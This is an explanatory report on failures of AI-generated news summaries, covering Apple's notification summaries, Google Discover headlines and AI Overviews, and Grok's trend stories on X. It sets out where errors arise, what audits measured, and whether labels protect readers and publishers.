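# Failures of AI-generated news summaries: the incidents, the audits, reader trust and product design

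## What AI news summaries are and how they go wrong

An AI news summary is a short text about current events, written by a language model and shown in place of, or above, the reporting it draws on. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, so when given an article and an instruction to summarise it, the model continues with a summary. Readers see these summaries on phone lock screens, in search results, social feeds, chatbots and browsers, and on news organisations' sites. The products differ in what text the model receives and whose name appears beside the summary, and these differences largely determine which mistakes a product can make and who is blamed for them.

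### The products in use

A notification summary is one AI-written line on a phone's lock screen. Apple's version, part of its Apple Intelligence features, summarizes several alerts from the same news app in a single sentence, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26*. The model therefore receives only the alerts, each a line or two long, and not the articles behind them. In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the programmer Willison (2024) understood the model to run on the phone and to have about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the models that power chatbots. The summary appears as a notification from the news app. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported that with iOS 26, the 2025 version of its phone software, Apple added the notice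 "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" and set the text in italics. 9to5Mac found that summaries for other kinds of apps get the italics but not the notice.

Google rewrites some headlines in Discover, the personalised feed in its smartphone app, and has tested doing the same in its search results. In one case from the search test, Google's model wrote the new headline from text on the article's page, according to a company statement in the Columbia Journalism Review. For Discover's "trending topics", the model instead draws on coverage by several publishers. The card shows the picture and link of the outlet it features most prominently, although that outlet neither wrote nor approved the headline, as Android Authority pointed out.

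A trend summary is a headline and paragraph about what users of a social platform are discussing. On X, formerly Twitter, the company's model Grok writes these summaries from users' posts, including jokes and rumours, and X publishes them under its own name.

An AI Overview is the answer that Google places above its search results. The search engine finds pages, and a model called Gemini writes the answer, which appears with links to supporting websites. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times report syndicated in the Miami Herald, notes that the fine print reads "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses". Outsiders cannot know exactly what Gemini receives. In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, an account of tests by the AI company Oumi, Webb (2026) assumed that Gemini receives the linked passages, but conceded that it may also receive other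 parts of those pages, or sources that the reader never sees.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also summarize news when a user asks about it. They search the web, read part of what they find, and write an answer under their own name. How often they link to their sources varies. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories to six chatbots and instructed them to cite sources. The share of answers with at least one link ranged from 84.7% to 98.3% across the models.

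Browsers now offer to summarise whatever page the reader has open. Google's Chrome does this with Gemini, Microsoft's Edge with its Copilot assistant, and the AI company Perplexity has built its own browser, Comet. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries from the three for *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. The model receives the open page, and the reader has the original article at hand, under the outlet's name. News organisations that put summaries on their own sites also give the model a specific article, one of their own. They publish the result under their own name, so they are responsible for any mistakes.

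### Four stages at which a summary can fail

**Choosing the sources.** Only products that have to look for their material go through this stage. A browser button skips it because the reader has already opened the article. Most chatbot errors arise here. Suzgun and colleagues sorted 1,497 wrong chatbot answers by cause. In 38.8% the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the same subject with different details, for a total of 71.5%. One question was about Indians' share of the world's merchant mariners. The BBC Hindi article behind the question gave 7%, but the chatbot answered from English-language maritime pages, which gave 10–12%. Suzgun and colleagues call an answer "smart wrong" when it follows correctly from the page the chatbot found but that page was the wrong one for the question.

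Those percentages are uncertain because the three AI models that did the sorting all agreed in only 54.5% of cases. The questions asked for details of particular articles, so finding the right article probably mattered more than it would for a request like "what happened in Turkey today?"

A model can have the right page and still misread it. Journalists who graded chatbot answers for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, found that some presented satire or opinion as fact, ASIS International reported. Models can also misread slang. Basketball fans who post that a player is "throwing bricks" mean that the player is missing shots, but a model that takes the phrase literally could report vandalism. An old page may have been correct when it was published, but a model that overlooks the date could present last year's prime minister as the current one.

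AI summaries sometimes contradict the source they link to. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview answered that there was no record of his induction, according to the Miami Herald report. Yet it linked to the organisation's own website, which listed him among its inductees. Xia and colleagues also found that browser assistants, mostly Chrome's, sometimes produced a plausible summary when a CAPTCHA (a test that keeps out automated visitors) was blocking the page. The researchers had to compare screenshots to find and exclude these summaries.

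When a summary compresses an article, it can easily drop the words that show who made a claim, how certain it is, or where it holds. The Decoder compared some of Discover's headlines with the originals. A report that one AMD graphics card was outselling a whole range of Nvidia's at a German retailer became "AMD GPU tops Nvidia". An Ars Technica headline telling readers not to expect console pricing for Valve's Steam Machine became "Steam Machine price revealed", which was false.

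Longer summaries fail in the same way on a smaller scale. Xia and colleagues checked 880 summary sentences by hand and found 163 that the article did not fully support. In one case, the article reported that Donald Trump had made "few attempts" to reconcile with a rival, Nikki Haley, but the summary said he had made none. Of the 163 sentences, 51 had attribution errors, which often arose when the summary merged two speakers and attributed each person's claim to both.

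Summaries can also go wrong when they are displayed. A correct sentence can mislead if it appears under the wrong name or beside an irrelevant link, and a false one does more damage under a trusted name. Google Discover shows the publisher's name beneath a headline the publisher did not write, and Tom's Guide's *Google is using AI to rewrite headlines* predicted that readers would blame the outlet for any error. That is a journalist's expectation, not a measured result, but publishers share the worry. In their joint report on chatbots, the EBU and BBC singled out answers that attribute an incorrect claim to a publisher. Labels and warnings are also part of the display. Apple shows red text about possible errors when a user first switches on news summaries, according to 9to5Mac.

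### Faithful, accurate and grounded

Researchers use three standards to judge a summary, and a summary can meet one while failing another. A summary is *faithful* if it states only what its source text contains. It is *accurate* if its claims are true, whatever the source contains. A claim is *grounded* if the pages cited for it support it.

Researchers distinguished a summary's faithfulness to its source from its truth before today's products existed. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted any passage that the source did not support as a "hallucination", even if it was true. In one example, a model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article gave no year. BBC journalists' own one-sentence summaries often contained similar true additions, and Maynez and colleagues argued that such additions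 are acceptable when they are factual, but noted that researchers had reached no consensus. Anyone who grades summaries has to decide first whether to accept true additions, because that decision can change whether a sentence passes.

Unfaithful sentences are either *contradicted* by the article or *unverifiable* from it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine contradicts the article. A summary adding that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is unverifiable, because nothing in the article supports or contradicts it.

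An AI answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. The Miami Herald report recounts a prank by the BBC podcast host Thomas Germain, who published a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that never took place. A day later, Google ranked Germain first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the victory. The answer matched the blog post, and a link to the post would have grounded it.

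A summary can also contradict its source and be correct. One article in the browser audit mistook a chapter title for the title of a book by Anthony Fauci, the former US health official. The summary gave the book's real title, which counts as contradicting the source under Xia and colleagues' rules.

A summary can also make a true claim that the page it links to doesn't support. Google's AI Overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, but it opened in 1986. The first link led to a Facebook page with photographs and no opening date, so readers couldn't have used it to confirm even the correct year. This is common. Webb reports that of 1,609 AI Overviews Oumi tested, about 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were correct and had every claim supported by the cited pages.

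A summary is faithful if the text the model received supports it, and grounded if the text the reader can open supports it. Only Google knows the full input to AI Overviews, so outside testers can measure groundedness but can only guess at faithfulness. The two standards are closer for browser summaries, but they still differ. In the hand-checked sample, 19 of the 144 unverifiable sentences drew on something else on the web page, such as the title of an embedded video. The model had received that text, but the auditors checked the summaries against the article alone.

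### A worked example

Suppose a news app sends three alerts in one afternoon: "Court issues arrest warrant for transport minister", "Minister denies taking bribes" and "Opposition calls for early election". The phone condenses them to "Transport minister arrested, denies taking bribes; opposition wants election."

The error came from shortening the alerts. "Issues arrest warrant for" became "arrested", which turned an order that the police may or may not carry out into a completed event. The app supplied the three alerts, so the AI did not have to choose sources. All three were correct, and none contained satire, slang or an old date that could have caused a misreading. The display made the error worse by putting the line under the news organisation's name. A label would tell readers that AI wrote the line, but it would not remove the false claim of an arrest.

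By the definitions above, the summary is unfaithful, and the word "arrested" is unverifiable because none of the alerts rules out an arrest. The summary is also inaccurate for now. If the police arrest the minister at six o'clock, it will become accurate but will still be unfaithful to the alerts the phone received at four. Willison recorded Apple's feature making almost the same mistake in 2024, when it turned a headline about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

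The same false line could have other causes. A search answer might repeat a rumour from a social media post, which is a failure in choosing sources, or mistake a report on a previous minister's arrest for today's news, which is a failure in reading them. All of these errors look alike on the screen, but they need different fixes. Better ranking of sources would not help the notification, but room for a few more words might.

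### What each kind of evidence can show

A case report documents one failure, usually with a screenshot. It proves that the failure is possible and often suggests which stage broke. It cannot show how common the failure is, because nobody has counted the correct summaries the product showed the same day, and because people share absurd errors more readily than dull ones. For example, *Google's AI-Generated Headlines in Search Results Spark Misinformation Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, records that publishers and journalists found rewritten headlines misleading. Calculating an error rate would require a count of all the headlines Google rewrote. Some cases are also hard to check, since Google may generate a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart.

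Audits measure how often a product fails by collecting its outputs systematically and grading them against a stated standard. The resulting rate is for that sample, standard and date. The rate depends on the standard. The journalists in the EBU audit graded answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context, while Xia and colleagues' accuracy score depended only on whether the article supported each sentence. The question format also affects the rate. When Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions in two formats, the chatbots got 86.9% right with five options to choose from and about 70–71% right without them.

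Audits that seem to disagree have often tested different stages of producing a summary. A chatbot has to find its sources, but a browser button that summarizes the open page does not, so a good result for the button does not refute a poor one for the chatbot. An audit of summary texts also can't show how they affect readers, a question that Xia and colleagues leave to experiments.

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different versions of a summary, for instance with and without a label, and compare what they believe or do afterward. Random assignment makes this the strongest of these methods for showing that a design choice caused a change. But experiments are less realistic, because participants know they are in a study and may read more attentively than someone glancing at a lock screen. The effect of a single session also may not last.

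Surveys that ask people what they use and whom they trust can describe a whole population, but respondents misremember their habits and cannot report errors they never noticed. Click records do not depend on memory. They show whether a reader opened a cited page, but not why. A reader who ignores the links may trust the summary, may have lost interest in the story, or may already know it from elsewhere.

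## Case reports: headlines rewritten by Apple and Google

Apple released its notification summaries in the autumn of 2024 and switched them off for news apps the following January. In the weeks between, iPhones displayed false news under the names of the BBC, the New York Times and the Washington Post. A year later Google began putting AI-written headlines on publishers' stories in its Discover feed. Those headlines contained similar errors, but Google kept the feature.

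### Apple's false alerts

The first error to attract attention occurred on 21 November 2024, when an iPhone condensed three New York Times alerts to "Netanyahu arrested; Jussie Smollett's conviction overturned; Matt Gaetz withdraws from consideration". The International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, but nobody had arrested him. Ken Schwencke, an editor at the investigative news site ProPublica, posted a screenshot on the social network Bluesky. BBC News could not independently verify the screenshot, and the New York Times declined to comment.

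A more damaging error followed in mid-December, days after Apple launched the feature in the UK. The BBC had sent an alert about Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. It began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court". Apple's version read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* later printed the two side by side. Apple's notification also summarized stories from Syria and South Korea, both correctly.

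The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, called on Apple to remove the feature. Vincent Berthier, who heads RSF's technology desk, argued that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice", according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*. 9to5Mac quoted RSF's statement that generative AI services in general were too immature for this use and "should not be allowed on the market" for it. Two bad alerts could not establish such a broad claim, since nobody outside Apple knew how many summaries the feature got right.

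On Friday 3 January 2025, two more false alerts appeared under the BBC's name. One said Luke Littler had won the PDC World Darts Championship, hours before the final began. The other said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, but the original story was about a Brazilian player, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025). Pearl's *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (2026) recalled that the summary also called Nadal, who is Spanish, Brazilian.

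Apple first responded formally to the BBC the following Monday, more than three weeks after the complaint. It promised a software update "in the coming weeks" that would make clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text. It added that the feature was still in beta testing and that the summaries were optional. This did not satisfy the National Union of Journalists, which wanted the summaries removed, or Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, who called the product "clearly not ready".

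The errors continued in the days before the suspension. Pearl writes that a summary of Washington Post alerts falsely reported that Pete Hegseth, Donald Trump's choice for defence secretary, had lost his job and that the Senate had confirmed Pam Bondi as attorney general and Marco Rubio as secretary of state. The next day, another summary reported that the Senate had confirmed Rubio's successor as senator, although Florida's governor fills that vacancy by appointment.

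On Thursday 16 January, about five weeks after the BBC's complaint, Apple released a test version of its next phone software, iOS 18.3, with summaries switched off for every app in the News & Entertainment category. A week earlier the company had said it was not planning to suspend them, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*.

BBC News was harmed by the errors and also did most of the reporting on the dispute, so its judgment of the product deserves some caution. The evidence for the errors themselves is stronger. Screenshots exist for several of them, they involved alerts from three news organisations, and Apple's public statements did not dispute them.

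### Why the summaries went wrong

Apple's statements did not explain the individual errors either, but the design of the feature makes some causes likely.

Editors had already cut each news alert to a line, so the model had very little text to work with and almost every word mattered. One MacRumors reader asked what the point was of summarising a notification that was itself a summary. The technology blog Pixel Envy cites an Apple summary that described a "vaccine lawyer" helping to pick health officials, when the story was about an anti-vaccine lawyer. Dropping the prefix reversed the person's position, and dropping the word "warrant" changed the meaning of the Netanyahu alert in a similar way.

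The Mangione alert may have failed because it did not name the victim or describe the killing. "CEO shooting suspect" is clear only to readers who already know that someone shot a chief executive and that police suspect Mangione. If the model treated "shooting" as an event rather than as part of a label, Mangione was the only named person in the sentence who could have been shot. This is a guess from the wording, but it fits the result.

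Combining several stories in one line leaves only a few words for each. "Netanyahu arrested" used two words for a story about a court, a warrant and its target. Grouping also puts unrelated names next to each other, so a model may attach one person's news to another. That could explain the Nadal error, but only if a neighbouring alert named him; otherwise the model added his name itself.

The model's size is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Apple's technical report confirms the size that Willison gave, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics used Apple's interface for app developers to have the model summarise 900 ambiguous social scenarios. In 15% of them, the model invented an association that was not in the text. An openly available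 Google model a third of the size did so in 6%, so a small model need not invent as much as Apple's did. The scenarios were constructed for the test and were not news alerts, so neither figure is an error rate for news summaries.

Willison concluded that companies should not let a language model summarize headlines without human review. Such review is nearly impossible for phone alerts because each phone combines its owner's unread ones, so an editor would have to check a different text for every user. The BBC could see a summary only if someone sent in a screenshot, which makes the total number of errors hard to know. Users could report bad summaries to Apple, but Apple did not disclose how many did.

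The summary then appeared in a notification under the news app's name and icon. The only sign of AI, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*, was a small symbol made of an arrow and two lines of text. Users who did not know what the symbol meant had no reason to suspect that anyone but the BBC had written the summary.

### Apple's remedies

Users could turn the summaries off from the beginning, but it is less clear whether they first had to turn them on. MacRumors described the feature as enabled by default in December 2024, but its article *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* called it opt-in a few weeks later. A reader's comment on 9to5Mac could explain both descriptions. It said that people who turned on Apple Intelligence got summaries for every type of app unless they opted out. If so, Apple was correct to call the summaries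 optional, but many users never decided whether to get them for news.

iOS 18.3 treated news differently from everything else. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported that other apps kept their summaries. Apple put these in italics, warned that they might contain mistakes and let users turn them off from the lock screen, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. So Apple chose abstention for news and disclosure for the rest. Personal messages were not free of serious errors: heise online mentions a summary that turned an account of a hard hike into a suicide. But a false summary of a friend's message misleads one person, who can ask the friend.

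The news summaries returned in a beta of iOS 26 on 22 July 2025 and reached the public with the full release that September. MacRumors reported that users could now accept or refuse summaries for each category of app. Only the News & Entertainment category had a warning, which AppleInsider quoted and which appeared in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." The setup screen also included a notice that the feature would sometimes "misrepresent the meaning of the original notification", according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*.

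Users had a second chance to refuse the summaries when the phone first summarised a group of news alerts. It asked whether to keep summarising that app's alerts, with buttons marked "Turn Off" and "Continue". 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* notes that this prompt appeared only once, while the line identifying Apple Intelligence as the summariser stayed on every news summary.

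Apple said it had also improved the summaries themselves, but neither MacRumors nor 9to5Mac reported any supporting figures. RSF had opposed bringing the summaries back while any risk of false headlines remained, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple's own warning shows that it did not meet that condition, though few products could, since human editors also publish false headlines.

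The red warning was still in place in August 2026, according to Pearl. The summaries continue in iOS 27, the 2026 version of the software. In *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*, Lane (2026) expected Apple's third generation of on-device models to make the summaries much better, and Pushwoosh has told its customers that many users will read Apple's rewritten text instead of the original alert. Both sources are posts by companies that send notifications, and neither includes a test of news accuracy. The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple has been negotiating multiyear deals to pay publishers for news in its voice assistant, Siri. According to Pearl's account of that report, the budget could reach nine figures. Such deals could give Siri whole articles to work from, which the notification feature never had.

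There is little evidence of errors since the return. The German technology site heise online covered the test version under the headline *AI summaries reactivated*, followed by "More strange news snippets from Apple". Looking back a year later, Pearl names no false news alert after January 2025 and suggests that the Washington Post errors may have been the last of their kind. The summaries may have improved, fewer people may have them switched on, or a mistake may no longer make news once Apple has warned of it in red. AI Forensics published its test in February 2026, five months after the public return, so Apple's on-device model was evidently still inventing details.

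### Google Discover's headlines

Google began testing AI summaries in Discover in mid-2025. In October it announced short AI previews of trending topics for users in the United States, South Korea and India, in *New AI-powered features help you connect with web content* (2025). On 2 December The Verge's *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* reported that Google was putting AI-written headlines on stories from The Verge and its competitors. A Google spokesperson called this "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users".

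By late January 2026, Google had made its experiment with AI headlines in Discover a permanent feature. Hollister (2026) collected further errors in The Verge's *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*, and 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a 'feature' because they 'perform well'* added several more. Android Authority had already highlighted one of the oddest errors from the December test.

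| Google's headline | What the linked article reported | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| "US reverses foreign drone ban" | PCMag explained that the ban still stood | Hollister |
| "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | A newer type of wireless charger rarely charges much faster than the old one | 9to5Google |
| "BG3 players exploit children" | Players of the video game Baldur's Gate 3 had found a way to build an army of unkillable child characters | Android Authority |
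| "Free GPU & Amazon Scams" | Amazon shipped a graphics card to a buyer who had cancelled the order; the article mentioned no scam | 9to5Google |
| "Glasses-free 3D tech wows" | The card described technology from a company called Leia, but the article was about a different company | Hollister |
| "ASUS ROG Ally X arrives" | The device had been on sale since 2024 | Hollister |

Some of these are compression errors like Apple's, but the Leia headline seems to belong to another article. Hollister suspected that Google had confused the linked TechRadar story with one from CNET. He found another card that had a headline about a graphics card maker's comments on a memory shortage but linked to a story about a memory maker.

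In its defence, Google says that a Discover headline "reflects information across a range of sites" and does not rewrite any single article's headline. A model that draws on several stories can easily write a headline that fits one but appears on another. PCMag's article warned that other outlets had published misleading headlines about a reversal, so the model may have taken the false claim in the drone headline from those outlets, and the card then displayed the article that corrected it. The model could also have misread PCMag's article, which repeated the rumour in order to deny it, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

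The defence is a weak answer to the complaint about attribution. A headline for a whole topic should not appear with one outlet's picture and link, and CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) pointed out that the cards often link to just one story. Google also argued that the feature "performs well for user satisfaction". It gave no data, and satisfaction is a poor test of accuracy because someone who reads that the drone ban is over and scrolls on has no reason to be dissatisfied.

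By January, Hollister saw fewer examples of blatant clickbait and more headlines in their original wording. Google had also dropped a limit of roughly four words that had produced headlines such as "AI tag debate heats".

Google was more cautious with headlines in its search results. In a separate search test, its model changed the headline of a Verge article about Microsoft's rebranding of Copilot to "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told CJR that it had no plans to introduce rewritten headlines in search generally, but would run similar experiments.

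Discover has since moved towards more AI text. In June 2026, *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026) described a format that puts a summary of about two sentences above the logos of the publishers it cites. The format had also reached the UK, though Google was using it only sporadically. One card cited 14 publishers on Jennifer Lopez's appearance at an Ariana Grande concert, but Nicola Agius, who runs search and Discover strategy at the publisher Reach, could open only the story from People. Readers who see 14 logos are less likely to credit the wording to one outlet, but they also have fewer ways to check it.

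*Google Discover now wants you to read and see less* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in September Google was testing a "Dive deeper" button that opens an AI overview of the topic instead of the publisher's page. The following month, *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) reported job listings for teams that generate AI content for the feed. These changes matter to publishers because, according to *Explaining Google Discover* (Rijo, 2026), Discover has been the largest source of Google's referrals to news sites since 2025.

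### Would a label have been enough?

In its first response to the BBC, Apple treated the problem as one of labelling. A label does address one real harm, which is that readers may blame a publisher for a false line that appears under its name, even though the publisher did not write the line and cannot correct it. Pearl considered this worse than the garbling itself. The BBC similarly said that audiences must be able to trust "any information or journalism published in our name". A MacRumors reader welcomed the new notice in iOS 26 as an important improvement whether or not the summaries were accurate, because Apple had been presenting its own words as those of other companies. How many readers thought less of the BBC is unknown.

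A label saying that Apple Intelligence summarised a notification only partly protects the publisher from blame for an error, because the word "summarized" implies that the publisher reported the claim. Someone who sees "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" beneath the BBC's icon, even with that label, could reasonably conclude that the BBC had reported a shooting and Apple had shortened the report.

Readers would still see the false claim. Berthier of RSF told BBC News that Apple's plan "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to find out for themselves what was true. Apple promotes the summaries as a way to "scan for key details", but a user who opens every alert to verify it saves no time. A general warning also doesn't show which part to verify. The Mangione notification contained one false item and two true ones, and the warning would have applied equally to all three. The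 Netanyahu summary would have been even harder to doubt, because the court really had acted against him that day.

heise online added that very few people check AI output even when the small print tells them to. It cited no data for this, and experiments on labels, which a later section covers, are a better guide to what readers do.

Apple's conduct suggests it came to doubt that the label would be enough. Ten days after promising one, it withdrew the summaries from news apps instead. The A.V. Club's *Apple Intelligence will stop summarizing news notifications (for now)* expressed surprise at the change. When the summaries returned, the label came with a separate choice for news, a red warning and a revised model. Because these changes came together, nobody can say how much of any drop in false alerts since then is due to the label.

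The Discover case does not show whether a prominent label works, because Google hid its notice until a reader taps "See more". Readers who only scroll through the feed see the false headline and the outlet's name, but not the words "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes". The Verge objected that the notice does not specify what the AI generated. It also does not identify Google as the source of the headline, according to heise online's *Clickbait directly from Google*.

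Jim Fisher, who wrote the PCMag article on drones, told Hollister that Google should use the headlines people had written. If Google needed a summary, it could use the ones that publications already supply to search engines. Publishers would then be responsible for their own words, including any mistakes. That would be harder for Apple, which wants to fit several alerts into one line. But for most of 2025, iPhones showed news alerts as publishers had written them, and the drawback was a more crowded lock screen.

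## Case reports: false trends on X and wrong answers in Google Search

Apple's notification summaries and Google's Discover headlines start from journalists' text, but X's trend summaries and Google's AI Overviews can start from anything people put online, including jokes, rumours and pages written to mislead. In the spring of 2024, X's summaries and AI Overviews both repeated such material as fact. X kept its users' posts as the source and told readers to verify the result. Google changed which pages its model draws on and which questions it answers, but similar errors have appeared since.

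### Grok's false trends of April 2024

Twitter, as X was then called, formed a team of editors in 2020 to explain its trending topics and brought in the news agencies AP and Reuters a year later, according to Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024). Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and soon laid off the team.

On 4 April 2024, X began releasing a new version of Explore, its page of trending topics. Each topic again came with an explanation, now written by Grok. Each had a headline, followed by a short summary and a selection of users' posts.

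One of the first day's headlines was "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles". Iran had not attacked Tel Aviv. The claim was plausible because Israel had bombed Iran's embassy in Syria earlier that week and killed two generals. While the topic was trending, Mashable saw many accounts with blue check marks, which X sells as part of a monthly subscription, posting the same copied text about an attack, along with an unverified video of explosions.

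Fact-checkers later examined a video that fits this description. EBU Spotlight's *Video claiming to show Iranian attack on Tel Aviv is from Ukraine* dates it to late March and quotes a post on X that said Iran had begun to attack Tel Aviv "with heavy missiles", the same phrase that Grok's headline used. But the fact-checkers saw such videos emerge on 5 April, a day after the headline, so that post may be a copy of an earlier one and not Grok's source.

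The other false stories of that month came from jokes. After an earthquake in New York, X users joked that the mayor would send thousands of police officers into the subway to shoot the earthquake before it happened again. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) reported that Grok turned this into a news item. The OECD's monitor also lists the incident, under the title *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation by Mistaking Jokes for Real News* (2024).

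During the solar eclipse of 8 April, many X users joked that they didn't know where the sun had gone. Grok wrote the headline "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled" and added in its summary that scientific authorities had given no explanation, although astronomers predict eclipses years in advance. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse* traced the headline to a run of nearly identical jokes, the most prominent by the comedian Michael Ian Black.

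About a week later, the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in the Golden State Warriors' loss to the Sacramento Kings. Fans posted that he was throwing bricks, slang for missed shots. Grok generated a story that Thompson had been accused of vandalising several houses in Sacramento with bricks. According to Engadget's *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference*, the story was fifth on X's list of trending topics the day after the game.

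### How a joke or rumour became a story

X's software chose topics by their popularity, which is a reasonable way to find out what people are discussing but a poor way to find out what has happened. A hundred accounts that paste the same message provide no more evidence than one. The people who joked about the eclipse wrote their own posts and had all seen the same thing, but none of them meant what they wrote. In both cases the software registered a surge of similar posts, as it would after a real event.

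Paying subscribers can earn money from posts that attract attention, so some accounts had a reason to invent a missile strike. Mashable inferred from the posts and X's product descriptions that the copied messages pushed the topic into the trends and that Grok then wrote the headline. The Decoder instead attributed the headline to users' speculation about a possible attack. Mashable's explanation is better supported because its reporter saw the posts on the Explore page, but only X has the records that could show which explanation is correct.

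Grok then took its claims from the posts. As far as outsiders can tell, its Iran headline accurately summarised posts announcing a missile attack, so a better summariser would have made the same mistake. To catch it, X would have needed another source, such as a news agency's report, or a rule against announcing a war based only on posts from unknown accounts.

With Thompson, the model misread the slang and then added details. Its paragraph mentioned shattered windows, an investigation by the authorities and a shaken community. It also stated that nobody was hurt, that the motive was unclear and that Thompson had not commented. The Decoder described these details as made up. The model probably added them because short crime reports usually contain such details, and a language model tends to continue a story in the usual way. The additions made it easier to believe that a basketball star had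 thrown bricks at houses. For example, the statement that Thompson had not commented suggests that a reporter tried to contact him.

The eclipse story had a similar line about the lack of an official statement. Such lines are hard for readers to disprove and can even be literally true. Thompson, for example, had issued no statement about the accusations because nobody had made any.

Grok introduced the Thompson story as "a bizarre turn of events". Engadget found it funny that Grok's summary called the story bizarre but reported it anyway. An editor would have phoned someone to check it. X gives the same story to many readers and promotes only a few stories at a time, so an editor could read each one before publication, as Twitter's old curation team did in similar work. This is not possible with Apple's notification summaries. Gizmodo's argument that only "enormous armies of humans" could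 prevent such errors therefore seems too pessimistic for X.

### What readers saw, and for how long

Small print under each summary read, "Grok is an early feature and can make mistakes. Verify its outputs." It did not explain how to verify them. Readers who scrolled down from the Iran headline to check it would have found the posts that had produced it. Many came from accounts with a check mark that once meant Twitter had confirmed the owner's identity, so the posts made the false story look better supported.

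Basketball fans took the instruction as another joke and "verified" the Thompson story in sarcastic posts, Engadget reported. If X counted those posts like any others, they would have helped keep the story trending.

Reporters did not record when X removed any of these items. The Thompson story was still up the next day. The only record of the Iran headline's timing is Mashable's report that it was trending on the Thursday of the launch.

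The headline's reach is also uncertain. According to Mashable, X placed the trending stories in the sidebar of its home page, where hundreds of millions of people could see them, and the headline was visible there during a broadcast by the streamer Hasan Piker. But Gizmodo's *The Most Embarrassing Blunders From Elon Musk’s Attempt at AI-Generated News* described the summaries as replacing the trending section only for paying users, a much smaller group. Nobody has published a count of the people who read or believed the headline.

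### What X's summaries draw on in 2026

In May 2024, after the April errors, X named the summaries Stories and offered them to premium subscribers. They still relied on users' posts and "not third-party news articles", according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk's X to summarize news events using Grok AI*. Musk promised better citations. He also said that Grok sometimes analysed "tens of thousands of X posts" for one summary, as quoted in The Decoder's *X's latest AI news is both ambitious and a recipe for chaos*. Using more posts would help against one person's mistake, but it would not have prevented the eclipse error, which happened because so many people were making the joke.

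The disclaimer changed too. The new version, which appears in Geek News Central's *X Launches Stories Delivering News Summarized by Grok AI* (2024), began, "This story is a summary of posts on X and may evolve over time." This was better because it told readers where the claims came from. It then repeated that Grok can make mistakes and that readers should verify its outputs.

As of February 2025, the summaries still drew on popular posts, and xAI, Musk's AI company, had no formal agreements with publishers, according to CJR. CJR thought the feature captured public sentiment well. It listed another false story, that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had been ejected from government.

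CJR cited tests in which Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism asked the Grok chatbot about the coming German elections. The great majority of the sources it cited were official websites or mainstream, nonpartisan news organisations. X therefore already had a product that could find professional reporting, but it chose to build the trend summaries from posts.

This arrangement still seems to be in place. X lets outside developers retrieve its news stories, and in November 2025 it published a sample story for them about a fall in the shares of Nebius, a cloud computing company. The story gives quarterly revenue of $214 million, a share price of $83.58 and an average analyst price target of $139.67. It comes with the May 2024 disclaimer and the identification numbers of ten posts, but no link to the company's results, so a reader who wants to check the revenue has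 to look through the posts.

In October 2026, X's developer reference, *Get news stories by ID*, had fields for a story's headline, summary, related posts and disclaimer, but none for outside articles. The record therefore did not include the better citations that Musk promised in 2024. Grok may still read articles that users link to, or search the web, without the record showing it.

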